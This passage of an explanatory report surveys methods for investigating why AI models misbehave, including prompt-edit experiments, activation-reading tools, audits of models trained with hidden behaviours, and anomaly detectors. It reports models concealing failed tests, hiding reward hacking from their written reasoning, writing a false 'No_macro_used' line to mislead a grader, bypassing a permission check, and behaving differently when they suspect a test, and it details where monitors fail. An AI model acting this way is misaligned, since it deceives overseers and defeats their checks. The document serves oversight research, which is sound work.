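However, the large study's formula gives each factor one effect, averaged over many settings, and has no terms for combinations of factors. A factor like the country in the funding email, which had a clear effect only after the investigators had removed several other motives, would get a small average effect. Shapley values have the same problem. The study shows which factors tend to matter, but an overseer investigating a particular incident still has to test combinations in that situation.

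### Edits that change more than one thing

The most common objection to prompt edits is that they rarely change only the intended factor. Replacing people with vehicles in the funding email removes the human-rights problem, but it also makes the business less likely to be illegal or to embarrass investors. Some of the 30-point drop may therefore be due to motives other than concern for human rights.

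Aditya and Gerson agree that this is a serious difficulty and say investigators rarely get an edit right the first time. They respond by checking each edit and revising it. The change to vehicles removed most of what it was meant to remove. Human-rights motives disappeared from the model's justifications, and mentions of ethical motives in general fell from 84% to 26%. Changing the author of the suspicious note might have affected whether R1 believed it. But R1 expressed doubts about the note in 12.2% of runs when the author was the earlier copy and 16.6% when it was the employee, a difference too small to explain the drop in concealment.

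Using several edits that have little in common beyond their purpose also helps. The two changes to the arithmetic test clarified what the user wanted in different ways, so they are unlikely to have had the same side effect. Better scenarios can prevent some of the confusion. *how to design environments for understanding model motives*, which draws on experience with more than 20 test environments, recommends ruling out ambiguity, conflicting instructions and confusion before investigating motives.

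Some results remain unexplained even after such checks. Aditya and Gerson built a variant of the funding case in which the surveillance served to relocate people for government construction. A general statement that the operations were lawful lowered the disclosure rate from 62% to 33%. A statement citing specific laws lowered it only to 46%, though one might expect it to be more convincing. In another variant, about marketing nicotine to young adults, the legal statements lowered the rate by at most 9 percentage points.

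A further objection is that different motives can lead to the same behaviour in every test so far. UK AISI admits that it has less evidence about why its factors have the effects they do. A goal conflict may lead a model to delete a message because deletion serves the model's goal, or because the conflict draws its attention to the option of deleting the message. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator can find a situation in which they predict different behaviour, as with the number of type errors. Such tests can rule out some of the motives being considered but can't guarantee that the right one is among them.

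Aditya and Gerson suggest measuring how well investigators understand a behaviour by having them predict how often it will occur in conditions they haven't tested. They have little confidence that they could do this for DeepSeek v3.2 in the test with the suspicious note, because the effect of the note's author depended on the reason given for the tampering. For a developer about to use a model in a new product, this kind of prediction matters most.

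Models may also behave differently because they notice that they are in a test. Kimi K2.5 wrote in fewer than 10% of runs that the funding email might be a simulation, and the disclosure rate in those runs was nearly the same as in the others. Aditya and Gerson infer that the model noticed the artificial setting but did not adjust its behaviour to it, though they still left those runs out of their analysis. This comparison covers only suspicions that the model wrote down, which is one reason to examine its internal activity as well.

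### What written reasoning leaves out

Investigators also get their list of motives from the model's written reasoning, which can leave out what influenced the model. Macar and colleagues studied this using multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions where the hint made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each question, they picked a run in which the model gave that answer and never mentioned the hint.

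They then copied the first sentence of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint, let the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the reasoning, and the rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. Across all the texts, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

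Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the model reasons towards an answer under a bias rather than inventing a justification for one it has already chosen. An investigator who searches the reasoning for a lie may find nothing, since each step looks reasonable. Comparing runs with and without the hint easily reveals the influence, but the investigator has to think of removing the hint.

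Training can make omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put pressure directly on a model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with "reward hacking" (getting a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features typical of such shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

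If the shortcuts also increased by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure was probably responsible. It was a small run and not part of any model that Google released.

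Even at the end of that run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading the reasoning would have caught most of them. Defenders of model forensics can also point out that they use written reasoning to suggest hypotheses and edits to test them. If the reasoning mentions a motive that had no effect, removing the motive will reveal the mistake. A motive that the reasoning never mentions is a bigger problem, because nobody may think to test it. Before treating a motive's absence from the reasoning as evidence against it, an overseer should find out whether training ever put pressure on the model's written reasoning.

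## What examining the actual run can add

A motive that is missing from a model's written reasoning may still leave traces in its activations, and developers already look for such traces when they audit new models. But an overseer who has the transcript (the text the model read and wrote) and can rerun the model needs to know whether reading the activations would reveal anything more.

### A test on everyday behaviour

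In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested this with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which automates prompt-edit investigations. It has four steps:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. A second model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours.
3. An AI agent tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each one, it reruns the target model and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
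4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One investigation was about the random-number function whose parameter names, "max" and "min", misled Gemma. Replacing only "max" lowered the error rate from about 87% to 17%, and replacing only "min" lowered it to 7%. This is close to the AND version of the concealed error, since removing either name was almost enough to stop Gemma's error.

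Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers, rather than the agent's explanations, many of which probably miss a cause. From each investigation they take up to four claims, each stating that a certain edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. They leave out edits with effects in between, which limits the influence of chance. The false claims are plausible, because the agent had thought those edits worth testing.

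A predictor, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.8, then read the transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five requests to one of three tools that read the target model's activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The predictor chooses a stretch of the transcript and asks a question about it.
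- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes the activations at one position in the text in words. It consists of two models, one that writes the description and one that tries to reconstruct the activations from it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction.
- A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into features with short labels. The predictor sees the 15 most active features at each position it selects.

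The scores below are AUROCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. An AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
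| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, or when the predictor could make more requests. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent spend a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool, again without success.

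The predictor did take the tools into account. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions didn't distinguish models that can generate text from models that can't, so the predictor correctly concluded that the edit would not help.

In another case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc" for a user who had not named a channel. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers (xqc is one), and the predictor wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

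The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims for which the edit changed the behaviour. Only three (0.6%) had a description, among those the predictor requested, stating that the feature caused the behaviour. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

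Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model has an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how prompt edits would affect its behaviour, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen. Llama's predictions were as good as Qwen's, and the same held with the roles reversed. The results therefore gave no sign that the trained models drew on information about themselves that other models lack.

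### What a model represents and what produced its output

All three tools show what a model represents, meaning the ideas its activations encode at some point in the text. An idea can be present without affecting the output. At the point where the coding agent leaves out its error, an NLA's output might include both the failed test and the request for a short report. Both ideas would probably be present whether the agent was protecting its reward or just being brief.

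CHIVE did not test contribution traces, such as attribution graphs, which also use the network's weights. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not reveal causal relationships, and that finding them may require access to the weights or circuits. Alternatively, they suggest, the activations may contain this information but current tools fail to extract it.

Even an accurate contribution trace might do badly on CHIVE, because CHIVE's claims are about what would change the output, and a trace doesn't show backups that stayed idle during the run. Networks with known mechanisms, such as the hand-built ones in AttributionLab, would be a fairer test of a trace.

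The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out activation patching and similar interventions because these would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. The test therefore doesn't show how useful the tools are to someone who also runs experiments, for example in deciding which edits to try first.

Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which researchers had used an NLA to find the cause of a strange behaviour, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, each model included the published cause in its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts, so an investigator might have thought of these causes without the tool.

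In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues warn against applying the result too widely. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation that the tools can detect. Developers also use the tools to learn what a model believed, which can be useful even if it doesn't predict the effect of an edit.

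But claims about belief often imply a counterfactual. One recent system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model, says the model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only because it suggests the model would not have bypassed the check if it had viewed doing so as illegitimate. Some readings are also taken after the act, so they may pick up a representation of past deception rather than an intention to deceive. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

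### Audits of models with planted behaviours

The same kinds of tools have helped in audits where researchers trained a model to behave in a certain way and hide it. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained a model to play Taboo, in which it had to make the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. An activation oracle revealed both the game and the word.

This task is easier than explaining a natural behaviour. The word "tree" stands out because it is active in the network but absent from the conversation. The cause of Gemma's mistake about the function, by contrast, was in the prompt among many other possible causes. An oracle's success can also be misleading if the answer is in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, which would give an overseer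 no information beyond the transcript.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder audit. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented documents about an Oxford study. According to these documents, the reward models used to score AI systems in training share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

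An AI agent had to find out that the model knew about these biases and was exploiting them. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found an NLA explanation that described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on general data didn't help. The NLA mainly helped agents connect the quirks to the objective behind them, which talking to the model had not reliably revealed. It didn't help them find many more of the individual quirks.

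Even for planted behaviours, these tools aren't always the best choice. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading activations. It had another model write many varied openings of texts and collected the target's continuations.

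Tools that read or altered activations raised the agent's success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Those models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, the agent did 3 to 4 points worse with these tools than without them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy results could distract the agent from more productive questions.

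The aim of these audits was to find out what a model had learned to do and hide, not why it produced one particular output. The researchers could check the answers because they had planted the behaviours. An overseer of an ordinary model has no list of known behaviours to check against.

### Investigations of Claude before release

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe cases from Anthropic's audits of its own models, in which nobody had planted the behaviour. In the case closest to the concealed error, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

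The NLA's descriptions suggested that the reported number, 491, came from an answer the model had worked out before it used the tool. To check this, the researchers computed an attribution graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91, already active when the model read the problem, influenced the final answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's result. The graph is a contribution trace of the actual run, and it supports the NLA's account by a different method.

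The graph supports only part of the conclusion. The descriptions mentioned deception when the model wrote the answer, but not before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive the user. The graph can't confirm this, because it traces the number 491 rather than the failure to mention 492. The source of the number was also easy to guess, and both older Claude models named it first in all ten attempts.

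In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the language long before the model used it, as if the user were secretly a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The activations helped to explain how training had produced the behaviour, and the training data provided an independent check. Prompt edits can show which words trigger the Russian answer, but not how the model learned to give it.

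In the third case, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a training task without macros, which are named shortcuts for pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line setting "No_macro_used" to true. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was thinking about a grader and meant the line to mislead it, though its written output never mentioned a grader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this kind of reading on Opus 4.6 in a simpler situation. A user asked for an odd number, but the instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When no reward was offered, it always gave an odd number.

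The researchers then edited the NLA's description of the activations so that it referred to a penalty instead of a reward. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations at one position. This made the model give odd numbers much more often than a random change did. The result is good evidence that the representation affected Opus's choice, but it doesn't confirm the reading of Mythos Preview, which is a different model in a different situation. An overseer could test that reading by removing the signs of a grader and counting how often the false line appears.

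NLA descriptions also need checking because they often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than specific claims, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several positions in the text. But they could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was thinking.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an NLA's statements are true either. An NLA first learns from another model's guesses about what the activations contain. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA first trained on entirely implausible guesses. This NLA reconstructed the activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

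### When nobody can run the alternative

In all of these cases, an investigator could have rerun the model with a different prompt. Readings of the actual run should matter most when such a rerun is impossible or uninformative, but they are also hardest to check then.

One such case is a trigger too rare to find by trying inputs. If an overseer runs a model fifty times and it never conceals an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. For catastrophic acts, a far lower rate would be unacceptable. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on explaining neural networks mathematically, gives a simple example. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. Its probability is then

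10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸,

and estimating this by trying random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows that all three conditions are necessary can estimate each one separately, with about a million runs each, and multiply the results. Three million runs are then enough. But they have to learn from the structure of the model and its inputs that there are three conditions and that they are independent.

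*Low probability estimation in language models* describes a first experiment on this problem. ARC compared two approaches to estimating how often a language model will choose one very unlikely token. One was importance sampling, which favors inputs likely to produce that token and then corrects for the biased sample. The other extrapolated from the model's activations. Estimating the probability of a single token is much simpler than predicting a catastrophe.

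After a model does something rare, the overseer has at least one input that triggers the behaviour and can usually rerun the model on it. But some incidents can't be repeated. A coding agent may have worked with a live website, a customer's database that has since changed, or other agents whose replies nobody can recreate. An investigator can invent replies, but the model may respond differently to them.

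If the overseer has kept the weights and the full text of the session, they can run that text through the model again and recompute its activations without the website or the database. They can then apply an NLA or trace contributions for the exact words of the report. They can also edit the text and see what the model would write next, but once it uses a tool, they again have to invent the tool's reply. Neither approach is reliable if the record of the session is incomplete.

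The third case is a test that the model recognises as a test. A rerun may then show only how the model behaves when it thinks someone is watching. Karvonen and colleagues mention this as a question with no clean counterfactual, because it is hard to change a model's suspicion that it is being tested without changing anything else.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They took 50 random positions from each transcript and marked the transcript as aware if any of the NLA's 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output.

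Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether their measure of the belief changed when the belief should have changed. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried. Adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised the rate, and subtracting that direction lowered it.

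These results support using the measure to compare tests, but not to estimate how strongly a model suspects something. In the blackmail test, the measure detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in words, probably because 50 positions are a small part of a long response. The readings also don't show whether the suspicion affected what the model did. To test that, an investigator would have to change the suspicion and measure the behaviour. An overseer can still use the readings to decide how far to trust reruns in the same test.

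### Asking whether an output arose in the usual way

An overseer may not need to identify what caused a new report to know whether earlier tests apply to it. Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to find out only whether an output arose in the usual way.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, means getting a model to reveal what it knows.) A model predicts what the vault's cameras will record. During training, nobody tampers with the cameras, and the predicted images show the diamond because it is still there. Later, a thief might replace the diamond and make the cameras show a false image, in which case the predicted images would look the same but for a different reason.

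ARC proposes to find the normal reason for the pattern in the training data, then test whether that reason still applies to each new input. For the coding agent, the pattern might be that its reports describe the job as complete. On ordinary jobs, this happens because the agent found no failed tests. In the run with the concealed error, it did find a failed test, so the normal reason can't explain the report.

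People wouldn't have to understand the explanation. ARC expects it to be a formal object, possibly as large as the network, which an algorithm uses to make predictions. But the explanation must be specific enough to distinguish the theft from the normal case. "The model predicts a diamond whenever the cameras will show one" is too general because it covers both. An explanation that is too narrow, however, would make every unfamiliar input look anomalous.

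Researchers still have no agreed definition of a "different reason". ARC has studied procedures that estimate a quantity from a set of incomplete arguments, partly to help detect anomalies. It proposed a definition of what it means for such a procedure to make only unpredictable errors, but rejected it because of obstacles even in simple cases.

Its recent theory focuses on a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for any type of network, an algorithm given a short explanation of the network can estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling can in the same time. For example, if the algorithm has as much time as it takes to run the network 100 times, its squared error should be at most 1/100 of the variance of the output, which is what averaging 100 random runs achieves.

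The algorithm must also reason from the network's structure. Suppose its explanation implies only that the average output is 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs it tries. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. ARC's algorithm should count only those 100 inputs as known exceptions, because it has found no reason for the others to be like them. To estimate 1, it would need an explanation of why the output is always 1. This requirement connects the principle to anomaly detection, since only a method that has identified the reason for a pattern can check whether that reason still holds.

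ARC has found methods that are competitive with sampling on several random mathematical problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* lists three of these problems, including counting the solutions to random logical formulas. ARC also reports progress on small networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu invite others to compete for prizes totalling at least $100,000 by improving ARC's methods for networks with random weights.

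No one can yet explain a leading language model in this way. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He is confident that good explanations exist, but thinks finding them is more likely to be impractical than practical.

### Simple detectors on language models

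Other researchers have built detectors that don't need such an explanation. These detectors record a model's activations on trusted examples and flag new inputs whose activations look unusual. They test for similar activations instead of the same reason because similarity is easier to measure, but the two are not equivalent.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with names from Alice's group, then had to look through harder questions with new names from both groups and pick out those with names from Bob's group.

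A typical detector measures how far the activations are from the trusted average, allowing for how much they normally vary in each direction. Other detectors use the estimated effect of ablating each attention head. They measure what would change the output and use it to infer what produced the output, treating an unusual pattern of effects as a sign that a different process was at work.

The best detector that could also learn from unlabelled test questions had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral but only 0.791 on Llama. Average scores on Llama were below 0.8 for every task except arithmetic, and many were close to chance. No detector worked for all models and tasks, and tasks that were hard for one detector were usually hard for the others.

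Johnston and colleagues also report separate results for questions where the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer. On these questions the output is the same whether or not the model uses the faulty rule, but the detector still scored 0.926 on Mistral and 0.806 on Llama. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that examining a run can reveal a difference that the output does not show.

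It is less clear whether the detectors responded to the faulty reasoning itself. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by flagging any other name. Using many names made the task harder on almost every dataset, which suggests that detectors had relied on this shortcut. A detector for work reports might similarly react to an unfamiliar customer or programming language.

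*MAD research update 2* attributes much of the gap between the two models to how far apart each model's average activations were in Alice and Bob contexts. Llama's averages were closer together, although it had still learned the unusual behaviour. EleutherAI, the research group behind both studies, called the results discouraging. If a model's activations are similar for honest and misleading reports, a detector of this kind will probably miss the difference.

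Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but not yet where they are high. One difficulty is that anomalies are rare. Suppose one report in 1,000 comes from an unusual process, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 10% of normal reports. Out of 10,000 reports, it would flag 9 of the 10 unusual ones and 999 normal ones. An overseer would have to investigate about 112 flagged reports to find each real anomaly, and the flag alone would not show what was unusual about the run.
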